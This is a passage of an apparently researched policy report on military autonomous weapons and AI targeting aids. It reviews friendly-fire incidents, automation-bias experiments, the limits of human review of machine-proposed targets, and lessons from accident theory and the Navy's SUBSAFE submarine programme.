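Key crew members also broke procedure by skipping steps that would have prevented the shots, and they ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Investigators called the ship's captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved the ship's captain of command about a month later.

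The Navy's explanations differ in emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion in the group, and doesn't mention faulty equipment. But officials told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis software. Joint training was also lacking, as the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group for only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

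A better review would probably have caught this one, though a review before fielding might not have. Aegis had been in service for some four decades, and its software had changed many times. The Navy needed to check, shortly before combat, whether this ship's IFF worked and whether its crew had practised with the carrier's pilots. The vice admiral commanding the fleet acknowledged that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group. Crews had not properly reported their equipment failures up the chain of command, so he would have had to ask about them.

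### Friendly fire and trial accidents since 2025

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports of preliminary findings that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired all three missiles. If so, a pilot was responsible rather than an automated battery such as Patriot, and the case is an example of misidentification but not evidence about autonomy.

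On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an investigation is under way. The Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term covers attacks on US or allied forces, not mistaken attacks on civilians. Anyone who counts incidents from official statements will need to search for both terms.

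Drone boats have had accidents in trials. In August 2025 Reuters reported that one stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were working on a software fault. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Neither accident was an attack. Trials are partly meant to find such faults, so these accidents are weak evidence of how safe the boats would be in service, unless the Navy fields them without fixing the faults.

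### Confirmed and unconfirmed autonomous attacks

Of the cases above, the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest example of an autonomous engagement that went wrong. According to Hawley, the system fired automatically at a track it had classified itself, and the officer whose order released the launchers did not mean to authorise a shot. In the Tornado case, the computer misclassified the aircraft, but the crew decided to fire. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, the captains made that decision.

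Armed forces have also used automatic modes successfully, as Patriot crews did against Scuds in 1991. It is well established that weapons have engaged targets autonomously in war, but uncertain whether offensive weapons that search for vehicles or people have done so.

The Kargu-2 is the best-known example. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used it, among other weapons, while pursuing Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in Libya in 2020. The panel said the weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link, which it called "fire, forget and find".

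The panel did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or say that anyone had died in one, though many news stories reported its account as the first killing by an autonomous drone. As with Russia's V2U, what the drone can do doesn't show how its operators used it on a given mission, so wreckage alone will rarely show whether it chose its own target. Investigators would need the drone's settings and logs, or testimony from the people who launched it.

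### What the public record leaves out

These cases are a poor sample of how autonomous weapons perform. Most involve older defensive systems, such as the Patriot and Aegis, whose crews rely largely on radar tracks and IFF to classify targets. A drone that recognises vehicles with a camera may make different mistakes.

Successes mostly go unreported, because an automatic gun that destroys an incoming missile seldom gets a public inquiry. Nobody can therefore divide the known failures by the total number of engagements. The Patriot's record in Iraq is a rare exception, but even its failure rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The system mistakenly fired on two friendly aircraft. Dividing by 41,000 flights gives the risk to a pilot on one flight, which sounds very low. Hawley gives the figure as two out of 11 engagements, an alarming rate that shows how often a shot was a mistake.

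Many failures stay partly or wholly secret. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the Gettysburg investigation's conclusions. Outsiders also can't tell whether any weapon that passed a senior Pentagon review has since failed, because the Pentagon keeps quiet about those reviews.

Which mistakes become public also depends on who was hit. Air forces and airlines notice when their aircraft go missing, but an army may never find out that its drone destroyed the wrong lorry far behind enemy lines. The public record of mistakes is therefore likely to be least complete for the weapons that now cause the most concern.

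The cases with published official findings compare as follows. The last column is a judgement, and hindsight makes it easier to say yes.

| Case | Rules and tests that applied | Followed? | What went wrong | Would a better review probably have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Rules of engagement, crew training | Yes, according to the inquiry | Crew misread largely correct data | Partly: the displays, less so the effects of stress |
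| Tornado, 2003 | Self-defence rules, Patriot training | Yes | Broad missile criteria, IFF faults, poor communications | Yes |
| F-16, 2003 | Patriot tracking and IFF procedures | Unclear | Patriot tracked a friendly jet, whose pilot attacked it | Possibly, by forcing a repair of IFF |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Launch procedures, launchers on standby | Disputed | False track, and a misunderstood order in automatic mode | Yes, when the Army began relying on automatic mode |
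| Gettysburg, 2024 | Navy procedures, group training | No | IFF and data-link faults, confused crew | Yes, with a check shortly before combat |

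## Does requiring human judgement prevent mistaken attacks?

People were in charge of the Patriot batteries and the Vincennes during the mistaken attacks. The directive's rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment" nevertheless assumes that a person with the authority to refuse, enough information to judge and enough time to think will catch the machine's errors. This assumption is easiest to test where software proposes targets and an officer approves or rejects each one, and nearly all the research concerns that arrangement.

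### What a useful check needs

An officer has real authority if refusing a target is no harder for her than approving it, but refusing is often harder. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who follows his own judgement and gets it wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the AI can say he used the most advanced tool available. Superiors may also be pressing for more targets. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that about two weeks into any conflict, forces are working through their prepared list and commanders start demanding new targets.

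Standing orders can take the decision away from the operator altogether. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) consider procedures that require staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. They blame any resulting errors on the leaders who wrote the procedures, not the operator who followed them.

The officer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine she is checking. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that outdated data probably led to the strike, though targeting software's role is still unclear. An officer who checked such a target against the same outdated records would have found no discrepancy.

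Sometimes the officer can't tell that there is anything to check. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how analysts had derived their intelligence. Careful review at the final step also can't recover options that the commander was never shown. War on the Rocks (2026) describes AI narrowing the options before the commander knows that a choice has been made.

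People catch some errors. Keating recounts a CNN report that American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried nuclear components. Somebody discovered the mistake only after military aircraft had taken off.

Of the conditions human judgement needs, time is the one armed forces are most deliberately cutting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions, while AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. It also reports that a team of 20 using Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, did what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. That leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate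 its results (Oliverio, 2026).

How much time an officer has to review each target depends on staffing as well as software. If ten officers on duty around the clock shared 1,000 targets a day, they would have about 14 minutes for each, while two officers would have less than three minutes.

The dispute over Israel's Lavender program shows how hard it is to tell which condition failed. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that commanders had instead chosen to accept a given level of uncertainty. If so, giving each operator more time would have changed little, because the commanders had already accepted the errors.

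### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it deserves trust.

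In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest military-themed experiment on both, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each person judged ten aircraft, some without advice.

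Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the cases where they received advice. Their reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. Those with the least background changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, those with a modest background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it. However, the differences are small, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

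In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When the algorithm was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

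The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. Judging by the number of trials, the researchers seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the participant already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The label had no connection with the adviser's accuracy in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues still take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in a real army it might be. If a weapon's tests are misleading, certifying it could make operators less likely to question it.

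Australian researchers found that AI advice, whether right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on decisions to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and the cadets decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of AI recognition software, which were sometimes wrong. However, the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and a study of 81 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

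In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in two experiments with 558 civilians. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or ally symbols. They then saw one of the images without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or ally. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed in the first experiment, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, they reversed it 67 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

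The most likely reason for the difference is that some participants had more evidence to check than others. The West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, and the Australians watched the stranger on video. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer. An officer who approves a distant target from a database entry may be more like Holbrook's participants than like the cadets.

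The study closest to real targeting suggests that military personnel distrust AI advice. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross report in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) on two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting aid. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human analysts than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The researchers found no automation bias. But the experiments compared two sources of advice, and personnel who trust human analysts too much could trust an AI somewhat less and still trust it too much. Shereshevsky himself warns against relying heavily on a single study.

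### A machine that is wrong 2 per cent of the time

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 2 per cent of them, or 20, are mistakes. An officer with ten minutes for each target catches 70 per cent of the mistakes but also rejects 5 per cent of the correct targets. With less time she catches fewer mistakes. The figures are invented:

| Time per target | Mistakes caught | Wrong attacks | Correct targets rejected | Wrong attacks as a share of all attacks |
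|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 20 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 10 minutes | 70% | 6 | 49 | 0.6% |
| 2 minutes | 40% | 12 | 49 | 1.3% |
| 20 seconds | 10% | 18 | 49 | 1.9% |

Even with ten minutes, the officer makes 55 wrong decisions (6 wrong attacks and 49 rejected correct targets), while the machine alone would make 20. Her review helps only if a wrong attack is much worse than a missed target. For each wrong attack she prevents, she rejects 3.5 correct targets when she has ten minutes and 24.5 when she has 20 seconds. That might still be worthwhile if the targets are supply lorries, but if they are incoming missiles, rejecting 49 real ones could kill far more people than the check saves.

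The last column follows from a formula. If the machine is wrong with probability *e*, and the officer catches a share *c* of its mistakes and rejects a share *r* of its correct targets, the share of attacks that are wrong is

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

When *c* equals *r*, this reduces to *e*. An officer who distrusts the machine and rejects half its proposals at random will halve the number of wrong attacks, but the remaining attacks will be no more accurate. Her judgement improves accuracy only if she can tell good proposals from bad ones.

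Faster checking usually means more attacks as well. In the time the officers take to check 1,000 targets for ten minutes each, they could check 5,000 for two minutes each. The software would then make 100 mistakes, and the officers would miss 60 of them. At ten minutes per target they would miss six, so checking five times as many targets would lead to ten times as many wrong attacks.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) supports the general pattern. In the experiment, 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw the photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, then the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time. They relied on the system more when they had less time. They were more accurate with its help than without it, but less accurate than the system alone.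 When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three durations. An earlier version, with faces that proved too easy, showed the same pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant.

Officers may catch an even smaller share of mistakes when the software is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that people show more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiments and Holbrook's, researchers gave random advice, so it was wrong far more often than a usable weapon would be. An officer who sees one mistake in 50 has less reason to stay alert. If engineers halved the software's error rate to 1 per cent, but officers came to trust it and caught 10 per cent of its mistakes instead of 40 per cent, wrong attacks would fall only from 12 to nine.

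### Can a human check make a flawed system look safe?

Critics argue that requiring a human check can do harm by leading people to accept a bad system. A government can answer doubts about its software by pointing to the officer who approves each target, and its engineers then have less reason to fix the software. Suppose a program is wrong 10 per cent of the time and officers catch 40 per cent of its mistakes. Of 1,000 proposed attacks, 100 would be wrong, and officers would miss 60 of them. A program that was wrong 2 per cent of the time would make 20 wrong attacks with no human check.

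Responsibility can also disappear between the army and the person who makes the decision, because the army can say that she decided and she can say that she followed an approved tool. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that regulators should consider programs that advise people as well as autonomous weapons, because speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort oversight of those programs too.

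Defenders of human oversight reply that training, better interfaces and limits on the pace of operations can make it work. Governments have accepted the point about training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias.

The West Point results are the best evidence for training, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They also took the survey three years later than the civilians and did better in practice rounds, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but they say they cannot prove that training caused it. Expertise alone also does not guarantee that people will reject wrong advice. *The unintended negative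 consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias towards a language model even when it was wrong.

The evidence on interfaces is mixed. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap in trust between AI and human sources. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation. These effects reduce undue distrust, but they don't establish that personnel caught more errors. Appearance seems to matter little. In a 2022 experiment, Aaron Gardony and colleagues changed how a display highlighted targets and found minimal effects on performance. Kahn and colleagues review research showing that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people verify the advice independently, while poor explanations can increase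 misplaced trust.

Limits on tempo have the most direct support, because Hua and colleagues varied the time experimentally and tested the same people at each speed. The participants were civilians looking at faces, so the result may not carry over exactly to military targeting. Long shifts could also impair judgement. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people looked for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. The cues didn't improve performance when participants were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

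Armed forces could limit the pace of strikes by capping the number of targets each officer reviews per shift. Shereshevsky considers restricting AI-assisted strikes to high-value targets, or presuming them unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm. He is concerned less with mistakes than with how much destruction an army could cause without breaking any rule if AI can find 50 lawful targets a day where analysts once found 100 in a year. But fewer strikes would also leave more time to check each one, although the army would give up some of the speed for which it bought the software.

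### Judgement at launch

The commander of the launcher-hunting drone exercises judgement only once, before launch. He may have hours to decide and can consult test results, weather reports and recent reconnaissance. He can't catch the drone's individual mistakes, but he can give it fewer opportunities to make them, for instance by shortening a flight over farmland.

Judgement at launch has its own weaknesses. The reconnaissance may be out of date by the time the drone arrives, and the commander has to understand error rates and traffic rather than recognise a vehicle in a picture. If planning software recommends the search area, automation bias could also affect the commander's choice of area.

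None of these experiments tested the judgement needed to set an area and a time limit for a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Participants in the Horowitz and Kahn, West Point, Australian, Holbrook and Israeli studies answered questions about one aircraft, person or strike at a time.

The experiments also provide little evidence about operator-supervised weapons, which fire unless someone intervenes. The typical failure with these weapons is an error of omission, in which the operator fails to stop a mistaken attack, and Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure such errors. The experiments are therefore more informative about software that proposes targets for people to approve than about the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon's senior review was set up to examine.

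## Can safety procedures prevent accidents in systems this complex?

Testing, legal reviews and human checks each catch some mistakes, but researchers disagree about how far such safeguards can prevent accidents in complex systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however good the rules are, and that extra safeguards can cause accidents of their own. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more optimistic, because they have found groups that run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents.

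### Why Perrow expected accidents

Perrow's argument concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means a change in one part quickly affects others, so operators have little time to step in.

A ship's automatic gun could be both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Suppose its radar shares a power supply with the IFF equipment that recognises friendly aircraft. A drop in voltage disables the IFF for three seconds, and the software classifies an approaching helicopter as hostile because it receives no IFF signal. Few designers would look for a link between the power supply and the choice of target, so the system is interactively complex. It is also tightly coupled if the gun fires two seconds later. If the gun had to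 wait two minutes, the IFF would recover before it fired and the fault would do no harm.

A real interaction of this kind occurred in 2007, when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line and their computers crashed. The pilots lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications, and got back by following their tanker aircraft, which had an older computer. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the 2012 directive, recounts the incident in *Army of None* (2018). He also reports that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The newer F-35 has about 24 million lines, so even that rate would leave 2,400 to 12,000 errors, though most are presumably harmless by themselves.

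Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre (2016) retells in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its warning light. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

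The relief valve was itself a safety device. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an even plainer example from the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. A weapon could fail in the same way. Engineers might give a drone a charge that destroys it if it leaves its search area. If false satellite signals gave the drone a position outside that area while it was still on the ground, the charge could kill the drone's own crew.

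Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because an inevitable accident can still be rare. A system with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year will almost certainly have one within 500 years, but has only a 26 per cent chance of one during 30 years in service. Dulac and colleagues also object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding backups. Engineers can instead simplify a system or separate its parts, and they can limit the damage without foreseeing every cause, as they do by putting lifeboats on ships.

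### Organisations with few accidents

The best-known studies of high reliability looked at American air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Dulac and colleagues list four practices that researchers credit for the safety of these operations. Everyone in the organisation agrees that safety and performance are both top priorities. A shared culture lets people on the spot make decisions within central rules. The organisation learns from near misses as well as accidents, and it has plenty of backups. Perrow distrusts this last practice. Backups help most when they fail for different reasons, so a second sensor that runs the same faulty software adds almost no protection.

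*Army of None* describes similar habits among the crews of Aegis warships. Months before a voyage, officers write and test the rules for when the ship's computer may fire, and only the captain can authorise their use. On arrival, the crew runs the rules with the weapons physically disconnected to see whether any local traffic would trigger one. A key controls the connection, and in a demonstration of the most automatic mode, Scharre watched an officer cut it again as soon as the missile launched.

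When Scharre wrote *Army of None*, the Navy's Aegis ships had gone nearly 30 years without another disaster like the Vincennes. The Gettysburg's mistaken shots ended that record in 2024. Several faults combined, which fits Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex systems. But poor discipline and training also contributed, so the case also fits the rival theory that well-run organizations can prevent such accidents.

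Dulac and colleagues argue that the organisations in the original studies were never a fair test, because they were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before anyone is in danger. The researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews can delay landings in bad weather. In war, speed and the mission compete with safety. This objection undermines the claim that good organisations can master any system, but it also suggests that procedures can create time to correct mistakes, since keeping aircraft apart is itself a procedure.

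### Nuclear weapons as a test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons. He searched formerly classified archives and found a long series of close calls. The evidence, he wrote, "reluctantly led me to the opposite view" from the one he had expected to reach. The case had seemed to favour the optimists, because nobody wanted an accident, the military took exceptional care, and no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by mistake.

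Two false alarms at NORAD, the North American air defence command, were close calls. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer led officers to believe a Soviet attack had begun, until early-warning radars showed no sign of one. The next year a faulty chip caused another false alarm. Commanders told the president's national security adviser that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and he was about to inform the president when they discovered the error.

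Sagan's abstract for the conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons why organisations can't make such weapons fully safe. Adding backups to a complex system often creates hidden faults that disable several backups at once. When parts of the system are tightly coupled, a failure spreads before people can contain it. People inside the organisation also have their own interests, which limit what it learns from accidents. Armed forces also face what political scientists call the "always/never" dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise, and measures that help meet one requirement can hinder the other.

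One could read the same history more favourably, because in 1979 the radars gave independent evidence that exposed the mistake, as a good backup should. But the lack of an accidental nuclear detonation is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023) compares people who rely on that record to a turkey that feels safer every day until Thanksgiving. By the arithmetic that testers use for trials without a failure, 81 years without an accidental detonation rule out only rates above about one every 27 years.

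Sagan's argument that safeguards fail, often together and unnoticed, is therefore the stronger one, though his study can't establish how likely a disaster was. Autonomous weapons also differ from nuclear weapons, because an army could tolerate an occasional mistake by a small drone but not by a nuclear missile. Scharre worries that this difference will make armies less careful.

### One flaw in many weapons

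Scharre measures the risk of a weapon by the damage it could do from the start of a failure until somebody stops it. He compares weapons that could all use the same faulty software to find enemy radars. A pilot fires an American HARM missile at a particular radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy can search a wide area for hours, but it can destroy only one target. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had used them all.

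The danger grows when an army buys many copies of the same weapon. Suppose it sends out 200 drones a day. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking a friendly vehicle, the army can expect an average of two mistaken attacks a day, and the chance of ten or more on any one day is below 1 in 20,000. Now suppose instead that all 200 share a flaw that makes every drone attack a friendly vehicle, but only in weather that occurs one day in a hundred. The average is still two a day, but the army would see no mistaken attacks on most days and 200 on a day with that weather.

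Tests of individual drones could easily miss a flaw in their shared software, because a thousand flights in ordinary weather would all succeed. Scharre contrasts machines with people, thousands of whom would hardly ever make exactly the same mistake at the same moment. That is true of slips, but less so of mistakes that come from habit. The Army had trained all its Patriot crews to trust the system, so their errors were related too. One advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every copy.

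An army can reduce the danger by fielding a new version of a weapon to a few units first, or by limiting how many drones fly at once. It could also keep a person in control of each attack. Human supervision did not prevent two Patriot shootdowns in 2003, but Scharre points out that the crews could stop the system afterward. A battery that nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft.

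### When opposing systems meet

Weapons also interact with the enemy's weapons, whose software is secret. For example, one navy's autonomous patrol boats might switch on a targeting radar when a foreign boat comes within two kilometres, while another navy's boats might fire as soon as they detect a targeting radar. Each rule might pass its own country's review, but together they would start a battle at the first close encounter, even if neither government wanted one.

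Scharre's main evidence comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Regulators concluded that one program had completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally take several hours, and that high-speed trading programs had turned the sale into a crash. Other researchers dispute the details, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with market manipulation. Trading programs probably made the crash worse, whatever started it.

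Stock exchanges now use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. On one day in August 2015, these breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. War has no referee to impose a similar pause, as Scharre also argued in Foreign Policy (2018). A navy could set its own boats to stop after one shot and wait for orders, but it would lose the fight if the other side's boats kept firing. Each side therefore has a reason to leave out the pause unless both agree to it.

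There is no well-documented case of such a "flash war", and Scharre still raised it as a question in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. But a national directive is a poor remedy for this danger because it binds only one side and, even if it requires tests against an adaptive enemy, it can't give testers the enemy's code.

### How SUBSAFE works

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the best example of procedures that seem to have worked. It began after the Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard.

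Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, inspectors checked 145 of them and found 14 per cent substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The Navy thinks that one or more probably failed, spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the pipes carrying the air that should have forced water out of the ballast tanks. If so, the Thresher suffered the kind of accident Perrow later described. Some acoustic experts doubt this account, according to Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, because recordings of the sinking contain no sound of such a leak.

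SUBSAFE certifies only that a submarine will stay watertight and can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy identifies every part that affects watertightness or recovery from flooding, and controls its design, material, manufacture and testing. Anyone who works on these parts must leave "objective quality evidence", such as a signed record of a weld. Without that record the Navy won't certify the work, however good it is. If a shipyard later opens a certified system for repair, the workers must sign for each step and restore the system to its certified condition. Shipyards and crews also inspect critical parts on a fixed schedule.

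After a submarine is built or has a major overhaul, auditors carry out a certification audit, reviewing its records and inspecting a sample of its equipment. In functional audits, they examine the shipyards, contractors, engineering offices, fleet and headquarters, and watch people at work. Separate offices set the technical standards, manage the submarine's cost and schedule, and run the audits. Each office can halt certification over a problem until the problem is resolved. Every year, staff also listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

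Even in this programme, reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy gave the auditors an independent office in 1985. The episode supports Sagan's point about the limits of learning, but the Navy found the problem without first losing a submarine.

### What the submarine record shows

Sullivan reported that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine, and NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains its ships, later repeated this.

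The comparison depends heavily on the starting point. Many of the early losses on Cox's list involved collisions, groundings or battery trouble. The loss rate was already much lower after the Second World War. Between 1946 and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines in commission: the Cochino after a fire and battery explosions, the Stickleback after a collision, and the Thresher. Only the loss of the Thresher is clearly the sort that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. The table shows how many losses one would expect from 1964 to mid-2018, when Cox compiled his list, if each earlier rate had continued.

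| Losses counted | Number before SUBSAFE | Expected, 1964 to mid-2018 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-combat losses since 1915 | 16 | 18 | 1 |
| Non-combat losses since 1946 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Losses like the Thresher since 1946 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The overall improvement is very unlikely to be luck, since the chance of seeing one loss or none when expecting nine is about 1 in 900. But much of the improvement could come from better boats, navigation and training. For losses like the Thresher's, the chance of seeing none when expecting three is about 5 per cent, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The Navy created the programme because of the Thresher, so a rate calculated from that one accident is probably too high. The count of zero also depends on Sullivan's judgement that SUBSAFE would not have saved the Scorpion, whose loss remains unexplained.

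Soviet and Russian losses provide a rough comparison. Cox lists five nuclear submarines that sank in accidents between 1970 and 2000, so modern technology alone did not make submarines safe. But four of the five sank after fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE doesn't cover. American submarines have had such accidents too. The Navy retired the Bonefish after a fire in 1988 and the Miami after one in 2012, but neither is counted as a loss because neither sank.

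SUBSAFE probably prevented some floods, because it found and removed the kind of defect that inspectors had seen in the Thresher's pipes. But the evidence doesn't show that it caused the whole fall from 16 losses to one.

### What an autonomous weapons programme lacks

An inspector can test whether a pipe joint holds at a given pressure, but target recognition has no equally exact standard. Unlike sea pressure, an enemy also adapts.

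Submarine crews operate their boats every day in peacetime, in much the same sea they would face in war. Drone units can practise flying, but they rarely meet real jamming, decoys and frightened people all at once. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI depends on many chances to train, while war is rare and unpredictable. Hawley, the psychologist who led the Army's study of the Patriot shootdowns, told Scharre that Patriot crews train in a "sham environment" that lets them believe they are better than they are.

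Designers and managers also have less at stake personally with autonomous weapons. Many of those responsible for a submarine go to sea on its trials, but nobody rides in an autonomous drone, and the people it kills by mistake may be strangers. The drone also has no crew aboard to notice trouble and improvise, an ability that *Army of None* describes as the main source of high reliability. Scharre concluded in 2016 that applying SUBSAFE's rigour to all autonomous weapons, across many services and countries, would be "effectively impossible".

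An army could still copy SUBSAFE's narrow focus by certifying only the parts that stop a drone from doing harm, such as the arming switch, the clock and the boundary of the search area. It could require signed evidence and repeated audits for those parts. This would limit the damage when target recognition failed, though it would not improve recognition itself.

### What each theory predicts for the directive

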